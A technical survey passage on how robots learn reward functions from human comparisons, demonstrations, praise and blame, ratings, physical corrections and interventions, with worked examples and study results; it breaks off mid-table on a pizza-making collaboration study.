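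In tests with simulated users who sometimes made mistakes, Bıyık and colleagues found that choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning in all four environments. They then recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks and 12 for a task with a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which method had produced them. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from their answers to those questions. Participants had first ranked the features by importance to encourage consistent answers, so users without that preparation may find the questions harder.

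The method also includes a rule for when to stop asking questions. The designer assigns each question a penalty, for example for the user's time, and the robot stops when no question offers enough information to outweigh its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this rule is optimal under their model. The robot plans only one question ahead, but a standard result guarantees that it gathers at least 63% as much information as the best sequence of the same length. These results depend on the robot's model of human error. If people struggle with questions that should be easy according to the model, the robot will overestimate what it learns.

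Robots can also learn from richer answers than a choice between two runs. Choosing the best of four runs can yield up to 2 bits of information, and users can compare runs on a named quality such as speed. Bıyık also describes a slider that lets users show how strongly they prefer one run. If the reward is linear and the user is perfectly reliable, a slider position short of the end fixes an exact relation between the reward weights, rather than only ruling out some possible weights.

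### Starting from a demonstration

Even well-chosen comparisons are a slow way to search a large space of rewards. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) therefore starts with demonstrations, which contain more information but are often of poor quality. The robot uses the demonstrations to estimate which rewards are probable, then refines that estimate with comparisons. The simulations by Jeon and colleagues support this order.

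Suppose a shaky demonstration passes close to the laptop, and the robot estimates from it that the user is four times as likely not to mind this as to mind it. The robot then shows a wide route and a close one, and the user picks the wide one. If users who mind choose the wide route 90% of the time and users who don't mind choose it 10% of the time, this answer multiplies the odds that the user minds by nine. The odds go from 4 to 1 against to 9 to 4 in favour, so one comparison outweighs the demonstration. If the robot had given the demonstration enough weight to put the odds at 1,000 to 1 against, it would have needed four such answers to conclude that the user probably minds.

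### Fitting a walking gait

Some users can't give a demonstration. The Atalante exoskeleton, made by the French company Wandercraft, has twelve motorized joints and walks for its wearer. The wearer can't show it how to walk, but can feel which of two gaits is more comfortable. Physical measurements are a poor substitute for the wearer's judgement. Energy use, for example, isn't a good guide to comfort because the wearer doesn't have to make any effort.

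*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) tested this with three able-bodied people. Each tried 20 gaits with step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres and compared each gait with the one before, which gave up to 19 comparisons. They could also ask for longer or shorter steps. Afterwards, each person walked with the gaits the system had rated best, average and worst, without knowing which was which. All three people ranked the gaits in the predicted order. This would happen by chance 1 time in 216, though a best and a worst gait should be fairly easy to tell apart.

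A gait has many settings besides step length, and ten values for each of six settings would give a million gaits. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that, in each round, estimates comfort only for the gaits people have already tried and those along a random line through the current favourite. It assumes that similar gaits are similarly comfortable, so it needs no list of features.

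Six able-bodied people each tried 30 gaits in about an hour, giving at most 29 comparisons plus any changes they suggested. Each then compared their predicted favourite with four random gaits. Four people preferred it every time, one preferred it three times, and one only once. In total, the predicted favourite won 20 of 24 comparisons, against 12 expected by chance. The method worked for most of them, but comparison with random gaits is a weak test, and the gait predicted for the sixth person was a poor fit.

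Preferences also differed between people. A measure of dynamic balance, in which the walker relies on momentum, predicted all of one person's preferences but only an eighth of another's. A measure of static balance, in which the weight stays over the feet, predicted half of the first person's preferences and all of the second's, so a single exoskeleton setting for everybody would have suited one of them badly.

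*ROIAL* (2020) extended the approach from finding a favourite gait to mapping how comfort varies across four settings. Three non-disabled people gave comparisons and ratings, while the algorithm tried only gaits it predicted would be safe and comfortable. More recent work applies comparisons to devices that assist the wearer's own movement. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) describes a hip exoskeleton that adjusts its assistance in real time as the wearer answers. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) also learns from each wearer alone, so it doesn't need data from many people first. The Atalante studies did not include people with paraplegia, whose preferences probably differ from those of able-bodied volunteers, as Tucker and colleagues acknowledged.

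### Do people judge summed reward or regret?

The Bradley-Terry loss assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. In the usual model, the probability depends on G(A) − G(B), where G is the sum of rewards in a clip. Their alternative puts the difference in regret in its place:

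P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

regret = V(start) − (G + V(end))

V is the highest return the robot could still achieve from a given state. This version of regret applies when each action has only one possible outcome.

Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away. In one clip, the robot takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will pick each clip half of the time. At the start, V is −5. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much more plausible.

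The usual model can even rank the worse clip higher. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall and another of a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total reward because it ends before the crash. Similarly, a clip that ends just as the cup begins to tip over the laptop may have a higher total than one in which the arm recovers and spills a drop. The two models agree if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. The choice of model therefore matters for one-second clips, but not for two complete coffee deliveries from the same starting point.

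To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues taught online workers the rules of a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid, with rewards expressed in dollars. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss, where lower is better, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. This means the summed-reward model typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of 54% and the regret model 57%, so the regret model was better but neither predicted individual answers well.

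Another test supports the idea more directly: even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model learned a reward that led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the other model did, but with about 180 or more, both always did.

Using the wrong model can also leave the reward ambiguous in a way that more data won't fix. If both clips have the same length, adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change which has the higher total. But it turns a reward of −1 per step into +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. Regret does change, because it depends on what the robot could have done.

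*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people compare behaviours by regret while the algorithm assumes they compare summed reward. The network then learns each action's advantage, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available. In the example above, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. Picking the action with the highest advantage works well in the same room. If the goal moves, the learned advantages still favour steps towards the old location, whereas the true reward of −1 per step until the goal is reached would still be correct.

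The regret model has drawbacks too. To calculate V, the algorithm has to find the best behaviour for every reward it considers, so Knox and colleagues use an approximation. The model also assumes that people can recognize the best behaviour, which is doubtful for a novice watching an unfamiliar robot.

Comparisons are also harder to interpret when chance affects the outcome. Suppose the arm takes a reckless shortcut over the laptop and happens not to spill. People will like this clip if they judge the outcome, but not if they judge the decision. For tasks with chance, Knox and colleagues define regret by the decision, so a reckless choice counts as a mistake even when it turns out well. But they suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

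Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, confirmed that the way people compare clips can be changed. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for this kind of training.) Showing people each clip's regret or summed reward brought their answers close to the corresponding model, and so did training them to use that model. Rewording the question helped only in some settings. The 2022 result therefore describes how people answered one question in one interface, and a designer may be able to get answers that fit the simpler model. In practice, the designer can't do this by displaying the numbers, because calculating them requires the reward that the robot is trying to learn.

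### Recent tests with human answers

*CRED* (2026) suggests that very few questions can be enough if the robot chooses them well. The method selects the two runs to compare and also designs the scenes in which they take place. Participants answered six questions per task. In the tabletop task, the median correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.97, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. The weakest method's scores also varied widely, with an interquartile range of 0.88. Six answers can distinguish at most 64 candidate rewards, so a coarse estimate of the weights must have been enough.

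The "true" reward in that study came from the task instructions. Merker and colleagues, whose questions target features that earlier data neglected, also told participants what to care about before asking them ten questions per task. Assigning preferences lets researchers score the results, but it only tests whether people can convey a preference they were given. People who have to work out their own preferences as they answer may be less consistent.

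When people use their own judgement, their answers can differ from the benchmark. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports that, in one kind of comparison, most of its five volunteers preferred the clip with the lower true reward because the other clip looked clumsy or indirect. The interface showed each clip's true reward to help with close calls, so the volunteers may have agreed with the benchmark more than they would have without it.

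*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes a test with answers from crowd workers, but it generates the comparisons for its real-robot data automatically, by pairing a successful run with a failed one and labelling the success as preferred. These labels take little effort to produce, although many tasks in the dataset had too few runs, or far more failures than successes. A robot can learn from them to deliver coffee, but two successful deliveries are never paired, so it gets no direct evidence about which one the user would prefer.

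## Learning from praise, blame and ratings

A comparison requires the user to watch two runs before giving one answer. The user could instead rate a single run as it happens, pressing one button to praise the arm when it steers the cup away from the laptop and another to blame it when it drifts back. The simplest way to use these presses is to count praise as +1 and blame as −1, then use ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize the total. The robot doesn't need to infer a reward function, because the user supplies the reward directly.

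### How praise creates loops

Suppose the cup is three steps from its goal and the run ends when it gets there. The user praises each step towards the goal and ignores steps back. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, going straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.95 + 0.90 = 2.85. But the arm could also step forward, step back and repeat this forever, which earns

1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95²) = 10.3

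An algorithm that maximizes praise will therefore never deliver the coffee. Extra praise for arriving helps only if it raises the reward for the last step above 9.7. Blaming each backward step works better, because it cuts the value of the loop to 0.5.

| What earns praise or blame | Going to the goal | Pacing forever |
|---|---|---|
| +1 forward, 0 back | 2.85 | 10.3 |
| +1 forward, −1 back | 2.85 | 0.5 |
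| +1 for any step along the right route, in either direction | 2.85 | 20 |
| +1 forward, 0 back, and reaching the goal starts a new run | 20 | 10.3 |

The user has to blame about as readily as they praise, and most people don't. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied 46 people who had trained a simulated car or a Tetris player. All but one gave more praise than blame, and the exception gave equal amounts. Eight people gave more praise even though their Tetris players couldn't clear ten lines a game. Knox and Stone also cite a 2008 study by Thomaz and Breazeal, in which 16 of 18 people praised more often than they blamed in the first quarter of training, when the learner usually performs worst.

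To see how this affects a learner, Knox and Stone took the praise that 19 people had given the car and had a standard algorithm maximize it. With no discounting, all 19 cars ended with the worst possible score. But those people had trained an algorithm that considered only immediate praise, and they might have adapted to a different one. So in a second experiment, 42 online workers trained a robot on a 30-cell grid, with the same discount factor in training as in the evaluation. The further ahead the robot looked, the less often it reached the goal, and 35 of the 42 patterns of feedback contained a loop. Half of the people who gave more blame than praise still created one.

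One remedy is to remove the robot's reason for avoiding the goal. If reaching the goal sends the robot back to the start and the praise continues, the robot earns 1 at every step by going to the goal repeatedly, as in the last row of the table. With this change, robots with a discount factor of 0.99 learned the grid about as well as robots that considered only the next step. When Knox and Stone blocked the route after training, 9 of the 19 successfully trained robots with a discount factor of 0.99 still found the goal, while none with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

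This remedy may not work on a robot arm. The grid was small enough for the algorithm to recalculate the value of every cell about 40 times per step. A version that concentrated on cells near the robot, as algorithms for large tasks usually do, needed an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for the original.

### Praise as information

Another explanation for the loops is that people don't intend praise as a reward. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested this with virtual dogs that had to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people responded to single steps by 24 different dogs, on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. Thirty-six of them gave feedback containing a loop that a treat-maximizing dog could exploit. Sixteen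 people praised dogs for being on the path even when the dogs were walking away from the house, as in the third row of the table above.

People might have noticed these loops and removed them if a dog had started to exploit them, so in a later experiment 180 people each trained a dog that learned from their feedback. Some dogs maximized reward, while others treated praise as evidence that an action was correct. All kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated praise as evidence consistently went into the house. The others paced up and down collecting treats, and their trainers did not cut back the praise that kept them there. A simulated teacher that praised mainly the arrival could train every kind of dog, so the task itself was not too hard for the reward-maximizing ones.

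These were virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles, so the exact proportions may not apply to a robot arm carrying coffee. But Knox and Stone found the same loops with a cartoon robot. People also seem to interpret feedback this way when they receive it. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same thing.

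### TAMER: predicting the user's judgement

If praise is a comment on an action, the robot can learn to predict it. Knox and Stone introduced this method in 2009 as TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A model predicts how much praise each action would receive in the current state, and the robot takes the action predicted to receive the most. The robot updates the model with each new piece of feedback.

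In the three-step example, the model learns to predict +1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, so the robot always steps forward. It avoids the loop because TAMER gives no weight to future praise, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) explains that the method assumes the user has already considered an action's long-term consequences when judging it.

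People seem to find such short-sighted learners easier to teach. For *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020), Chuang, Zhang and colleagues recruited 791 people to train virtual dogs whose learning settings varied. An ideal teacher who knew how the dogs learned would have needed 11 steps on average at any discount factor. The human teachers were less efficient, but did best with dogs that discounted the future heavily and learned quickly.

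TAMER has the same drawback as copying demonstrations, because it learns which steps the user likes but not what the steps are for. The blocked-route test on the grid suggests that if someone puts a box in the arm's usual path, the user has to teach the detour step by step.

### COACH: feedback relative to current behaviour

TAMER also assumes that people give an action the same feedback throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that feedback also depends on how well the learner was already performing. They told people that a virtual dog was already bad, alright or good at a task, and had it demonstrate this in two runs. In the third run, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of that route an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3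 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore interprets feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage over the robot's current policy:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the return from following that policy from s. Suppose going over the laptop has a return of 0, a narrow detour 1 and a wide detour 2. While the arm nearly always goes over the laptop, V is about 0, so the narrow detour's advantage, Q − V, is about 1 and the user praises it. Once the arm nearly always takes the wide detour, V is about 2. The narrow detour's advantage is then about −1, so the user blames it, while the wide detour's advantage is about 0, so the user can stop praising it.

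After each piece of feedback f, COACH adjusts the settings θ of the policy π:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π is the direction that makes the action more probable, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Dividing by the action's current probability prevents common actions from being favored just because the user sees and judges them more often. When the user gives no feedback, f is 0 and the robot keeps what it has learned.

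MacGlashan and colleagues proved that the policy converges to a local optimum if the feedback matches the advantage. Their experiment suggests that people's feedback matches it only roughly. When a dog that had performed alright repeated its route, the advantage of doing so was about 0, but people gave it clearly negative feedback.

They also trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, in five behaviours, such as following a ball. COACH learned all five in under two minutes each, whereas TAMER learned three. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who used teaching strategies that COACH was designed for, so a novice might see a smaller difference.

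TAMER also had a fault on the TurtleBot, where praise could make an action less likely. The trainer praised the robot many times for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer praised it once for this, it drove forward. Suppose the model had predicted 5 for staying and 3 for driving. TAMER treats a single press for praise as a new example with a value of 1, which can pull the prediction for staying below 3. With COACH, any praise makes the action more likely.

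Trainers praise a robot less as training goes on, either because it has improved or because they are tired. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an agent designed to counter this by behaving worse whenever feedback slowed. The agent received more feedback, but its performance fell.

### Policy shaping: feedback as a vote

Policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, treats each piece of feedback as a vote on whether an action is right. Suppose a user's votes are independent and correct 80% of the time, and the robot initially gives the action a 50% chance of being right. One vote in favour raises that probability to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. Further praise raises the probability again but doesn't make the action more valuable, so the robot gains nothing by going back to collect more.

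The dogs that learned the whole task in the experiment by Ho and colleagues used similar inference, which is good evidence for the general approach. But like TAMER, policy shaping assumes that the user's standard stays fixed. If the user praises the narrow detour early in training and blames it later, the praise and blame cancel out, and the robot's estimate returns to 50% when it should have learned that a better route exists.

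### When praise arrives late

All these methods have to work out which action the user meant. People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event, and by then the arm may be doing something else. TAMER divides each press among recent actions according to how likely each one is to have prompted it. If the arm takes a step every 0.2 seconds and any delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely, a press worth +1 adds a third of a point to each of the three steps in that window. Some of the credit goes to the wrong steps, but over many presses the right ones should receive the most.

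COACH shifts feedback back in time by a fixed delay, about 0.2 seconds on the TurtleBot, and then applies it to earlier actions with decreasing strength. Ordinary feedback lost 5% of its strength per step, so at 30 steps a second, an action one second earlier received about 21% of the full effect. Feedback from a +4 button lost only 0.01% per step, so an action a minute earlier received about 83%. The trainer used this button to reward a complete sequence, such as turning to the cylinder, driving up to it and stopping.

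Both methods apply feedback only to past actions. If a user praises the arm for a turn it seems about to make, the credit goes to whatever it was doing before.

### Ratings on a scale

Timing matters less if the user grades a run after it ends. A grade can also show that two runs are both bad, which a choice between them can't. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses only the order of the grades, to avoid the trouble that Christiano and colleagues had with scores that varied widely in size.

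Their method, R4, takes one run from each grade, adds up the rewards that the current model gives each run, and ranks the runs by these totals. The loss is the average squared difference between rank and grade. Suppose a user grades three coffee runs as okay (1), good (2) and bad (0), but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

(1² + 0² + 1²) / 3 = 0.67

and it would be zero if the model swapped the first and third runs. Ordinary ranks change in jumps, which gives the learning algorithm no direction for small improvements. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks that change smoothly with the totals.

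An earlier rating method by White and colleagues (2024) sets boundaries between the grades and pulls all runs with the same grade towards the same total reward. R4 lets their totals differ, so if two deliveries are both "good" but one leaves more room around the laptop, the model can give that one a higher reward, although the grades provide no evidence that it should. Kharyal and colleagues proved that, if people grade without error, the rewards that minimize the loss are exactly those that rank higher-graded runs above lower-graded ones. If people make random errors, the order should still be right as long as better runs get higher grades on average.

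In a test of the method, eight people graded clips of a simulated arm reaching for a target, a one-legged hopping robot, or both. They chose how many grades to use and could add new ones if a clip fell outside their scale. They used between 4 and 12 grades, very unevenly, and some grades went to only one clip.

When people use the grades unevenly, the robot can learn less from each rating. Four equally common grades carry up to 2 bits of information per clip. If one grade covers 85% of the clips and the other three cover 5% each, the maximum is 0.85 bits, less than a well-chosen comparison can provide. Uneven grading also gives clips in rare grades more influence on R4. The method draws one clip from every grade, so a clip alone in its grade appears in every draw, while one of 40 clips in the same grade appears in one draw out of 40. A careless grade for the lone clip could therefore do much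 more damage.

Even so, R4 learned useful rewards from 100 ratings per person for each task. Its hopping robots scored an average of 1,410 on the benchmark's own reward, compared with 724 for the earlier rating method, and R4 also did better on the reaching task. It trained a separate model for each person, so users didn't have to agree on what a rating of 3 meant.

Participants rated their workload at 2.05 out of 7, but the first three didn't receive the questionnaire, and nobody tried comparing clips as a baseline. Participants often gave different grades to clips with similar benchmark scores. Kharyal and colleagues think these grades reflect preferences that the benchmark misses, but they could equally reflect inconsistency. The study can't distinguish these explanations, because it told participants what good behaviour looked like and used the benchmark to evaluate the results.

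## Learning from corrections and interruptions

A user who sees the arm heading for the laptop can push the arm away instead of waiting to grade the run afterwards. Robots that work near people usually respond to a push with impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if springs attached it to its planned path. The arm gives way, which is safer for the user, but it returns to the old path as soon as they let go, so they have to keep pushing until the cup is past the laptop.

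Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that a deliberate push is evidence that the robot's reward function is wrong, because a robot with the right one wouldn't need pushing. Their robot updates its reward weights during the push and replans the rest of its trajectory. The new weights apply everywhere, so an arm pushed away from one laptop should also keep away from a second one farther along the table.

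### From a push to new reward weights

The robot bends its planned path to follow the push, then compares this corrected path with the planned one:

new weights = old weights + α × (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path))

Here Φ lists the feature totals of a path, and α sets the size of the update. If the corrected path has more of a feature than the planned one, the weight of that feature goes up.

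This rule comes from the noisily rational model. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that people prefer paths with a high reward but also try to save effort, so they are less likely to push the arm far from its plan. The robot looks for the most probable weights given all the pushes so far and a prior centred on its initial weights. The effort term doesn't depend on the weights, so it drops out, and an approximation replaces the sum over all possible paths. In the resulting rule, α is the variance of the prior, so a robot that is less sure of its initial weights should learn more from each push.

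Ten people tested the method on a seven-jointed arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. They used less force, spent less time pushing and got behaviour closer to the target than with impedance control alone. They rated the learning robot's understanding at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other robot. They did not find it more predictable, and one participant said it seemed "to fall into another mode" after a hard push. The other robot couldn't learn at all, so the comparison was an easy one. Each task also had only one wrong weight, so a push couldn't teach the wrong feature.

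A robot could also keep the bent path without learning any weights. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) simulated this for the laptop task in *Physical Interaction as Communication* and found that the robot needed more corrections than one that learned weights. Bending changes the path mainly near the push, whereas a new weight changes the whole route. The learning robot avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections.

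### When a push also tilts the cup

People can't easily change only one thing when they push a seven-jointed arm. Suppose a user moves the cup from 10 to 25 cm away from the laptop but accidentally tilts it by 5 degrees. To compare centimetres with degrees, the robot needs both features on a common scale. Say the laptop feature falls from 1 at the laptop to 0 at 30 cm away, and the tilt feature rises from 0 for an upright cup to 1 at 20 degrees.

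The push then lowers the laptop feature from 0.67 to 0.17 and raises the tilt feature from 0 to 0.25. If this lasts for five steps, the totals change by −2.5 and +1.25. With α at 0.1, the weights change as follows:

| | Laptop weight | Tilt weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0 | −0.30 |
| After updating both weights | −0.25 | −0.175 |
| After updating only the laptop weight | −0.25 | −0.30 |

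A robot that updates both weights learns to avoid the laptop, but it also lowers the weight on keeping the cup level by about 40%. The user may then have to push the robot again to undo that unintended change.

Losey and colleagues therefore assume that each push is meant to correct one feature, and update only the feature whose total changes most, an approach four of them first proposed in 2018. The user can still teach several features with several pushes. But which feature is updated depends on how the features are scaled. If the tilt feature reached 1 at 8 degrees, its total would change by 3.1, more than the laptop total. The robot would then learn nothing about the laptop and stop penalizing tilt.

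In a simulation, a user who tended to pull the robot arm towards their own body had to correct it at an average of 3.6 time steps when the robot learned about one feature at a time, and 5.2 when it updated all features at once. Twelve people then tried both methods on a real arm. When the cup's angle and height were both wrong, learning one feature at a time gave a more accurate final reward. When only the height was wrong, this method kept the angle closer to correct but learned the height less well, possibly because the robot learned nothing about height from pushes that changed the angle most.

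The one-feature method led to fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, and participants felt less need to undo their corrections. But it didn't reduce how hard or how long they pushed, and the arm's movements were about equally good overall with either method. Participants knew which method they were using, which may have influenced their ratings.

Both methods treat each push separately. If a user pushes the cup away from the laptop and then straightens it, the two pushes make more sense together. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes how to learn from the whole sequence. The user could also explain a push in words. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes that the robot learn less from a push that no known feature explains.

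### What an emergency stop tells the robot

A push shows the robot which way to move, while a stop tells it only that something is wrong. Jeon and colleagues treat a stop as a choice for the robot to stand still, which can make it far too cautious. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interpret a press of a "not acceptable" button more weakly, as meaning that the robot should have done something else, without assuming what.

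For example, in the coffee task, suppose that a user who minds about the laptop gives every detour a reward of 2 and the straight line 1, while a user who doesn't mind gives every route 2. The robot initially considers the two kinds of user equally likely and assumes β = 1. If there is only one detour, a stop on the straight line raises the probability that the user minds to 59%, as much as a direct comparison would. If there are three detours, it raises the probability only to 54%, because even a user who doesn't mind would probably choose one of the detours.

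Some methods also learn from when people don't stop the robot, assuming that people interrupt whenever they see a problem. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 60 people. Each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape in the matching hole. Without intervention, the arm would have succeeded 75% of the time for half of the participants and 25% for the rest.

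People more often failed to give necessary corrections to the robot that performed poorly, and more often gave unnecessary ones to the robot that performed well. The researchers had expected the opposite. A robot that treats a lack of correction as approval could therefore overrate its behaviour early in training, when it makes the most mistakes. The study did support the assumption that people trade effort for precision, since more precise corrections took more physical effort.

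### What the timing of a correction adds

When a person steps in to correct a robot can help it work out what they want. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, found that timing improved the robot's guesses about where the person wanted its arm to go when it knew only where they had grasped the arm and which way they had started to push. Timing added little once the robot knew where they had let go.

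Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, went further and turned the whole course of a correction into preference comparisons. They used 876 corrections from the shape-placing experiments, which they attribute to 120 people, although the 2025 paper describes 60. They trained a network on these corrections to estimate the value of each moment, meaning how well the person thinks the run is going. Its inputs include the distance to the goal and how directly the arm is moving towards it.

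The comparisons from after the intervention assume that the corrected path is better than the rest of the planned one. The network can learn this from the average values of the two paths, or from their values at 30 matched points. For the time before the intervention, Wang and Fitzgerald tested two hypotheses:

- **Falling value.** The run gets steadily worse until the person steps in, so each moment is better than the next.
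- **Peak and drop.** The run gets better at first and then worse. Nobody observes the peak, so the algorithm alternates between estimating its position and retraining the network.

Falling value did better than peak and drop on both of Wang and Fitzgerald's tests, although peak and drop seems the more natural description when the arm starts out towards the right side of the table and then turns towards the laptop.

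The first test was goal inference, in which the model assigns a probability to each square centimetre of a 40 by 60 cm workspace. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when these probabilities match a target distribution centred on the true goal. Spreading the probability evenly would score about 2.8. The second test was correction forecasting, which measures the average error in predicting how long it will be until the person intervenes. These are the scores from the runs that compared possible settings, and lower is better:

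| Source of the comparisons | Goal inference | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| After: average values | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| After: 30 matched points | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Before: falling value | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Before: peak and drop | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The matched points were best for finding the goal, and falling value was best for forecasting. Comparing neighbouring moments worked better than comparing all pairs, which suggests that people react more to recent changes than to the whole history of a run. Linear value functions did badly on goal inference, scoring between 1.6 and 2.9, so some were no better than an even spread.

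Wang and Fitzgerald then combined falling value with the matched points, and compared the result with a version of MILE that they had adapted to learn values instead of a policy. In MILE, which Korkmaz and Bıyık published in 2025, a person intervenes when their preferred action is better than the one they expect from the robot by more than some threshold. The combined model did significantly better than the adapted MILE on both tests. It also did about as well for people whose corrections it had not seen in training, whereas the adapted MILE became worse at finding their goals. The original MILE might compare differently.

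The combined model did not do significantly better than falling value alone on either test. So there is only weak evidence that a robot needs comparisons from both before and after the intervention, even though the two kinds have different strengths. Every run in the data included a correction, so the forecasts concern when a person will step in, not whether they will. An error of 0.94 seconds is also large for an arm moving at 20 cm a second, which would travel 19 cm in that time. No robot used the learned values to choose its movements, so it isn't known whether doing so would reduce the need for corrections.

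### When people intervene late

Some people intervene late because they are distracted, and others wait to see whether the robot will recover. A user who grabs the robot's arm when it has already carried a cup over a laptop shows the robot how to move the cup away, but not how to avoid carrying it there.

The timing of an intervention matters for robots that retrain their policy on the actions people take after intervening, a method that also supplies training data for large robot policies. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured the effect of timing with a simulated humanoid and a computer-generated expert. With the same amount of data, the average reward was 4,165 when the expert intervened early and 3,343 when it intervened late.

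One response is to train the policy to avoid what the robot was doing just before an intervention. Expert Intervention Learning, an earlier method by Spencer and colleagues, labels everything in a short window before the intervention as bad. If people may intervene late, the window has to be longer, and it then includes many moments when the robot was doing nothing wrong.

Zhu and colleagues ask the person afterwards to rate how late they intervened, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that had already happened or that they couldn't prevent. The robot then learns a cost from pairs of clips. It assumes a clip ending in an intervention has a higher cost than one without, but only if the person was at least as strict when they let the second clip pass. A clip that a distracted user ignored could be worse than one that an attentive user interrupted, so the robot doesn't compare those.

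People supervised the policies in three simulated driving tasks. The table gives the share of test runs that ended in a crash or with the car off the road or on the wrong side:

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the person's actions | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| Preference comparisons | 83% | 32% | 46% |
| Learning from delayed interventions | 34% | 24% | 40% |

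The large improvement on the highway required more than 2,200 interventions. Part of it came from extra runs without a supervisor, in which the system labelled crashes automatically. Without these runs, the failure rate was 50%. The rate was 58% when the system replaced people's own ratings of their delays with the delay they had been asked to aim for, so the ratings matter. Nobody has yet shown that people can rate their delays well enough on a real arm, where they also have to judge how hard it was to reach the cup in time.

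### Learning from what the user does

A person who works alongside a robot also reveals preferences by how they do their own part of the task. If the person always carries their mug around the laptop, the robot could infer that it should do the same. Researchers call this implicit feedback, because the person isn't trying to teach.

Candon and colleagues tested the idea with a robot that passes ingredients to a person making a pizza. Both know which toppings the pizza needs, but the robot doesn't know in what order the person wants them or how many they want on the worktable at once. Eight reward weights, shared by both partners, describe these preferences. When the person adds cheese before sauce, the robot treats this as a noisily rational choice over the other actions and learns to pass the cheese first. It combines this evidence with explicit feedback from two buttons, one for acceptable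 behaviour and one for unacceptable.

The researchers first ran 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, then recruited 21 people who each made three pizzas with a real robot arm. Each participant chose a preference from a list and made a practice pizza. The researchers used this to estimate one β for the participant's actions and another for their button presses. A second robot sometimes reminded participants to give feedback. The arm did not adapt during the session because the researchers analysed the data afterwards.

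| Feedback used | Error in weights, simulated people | Error in weights, real people | Robot actions that went against the preference, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.01 | 47% |
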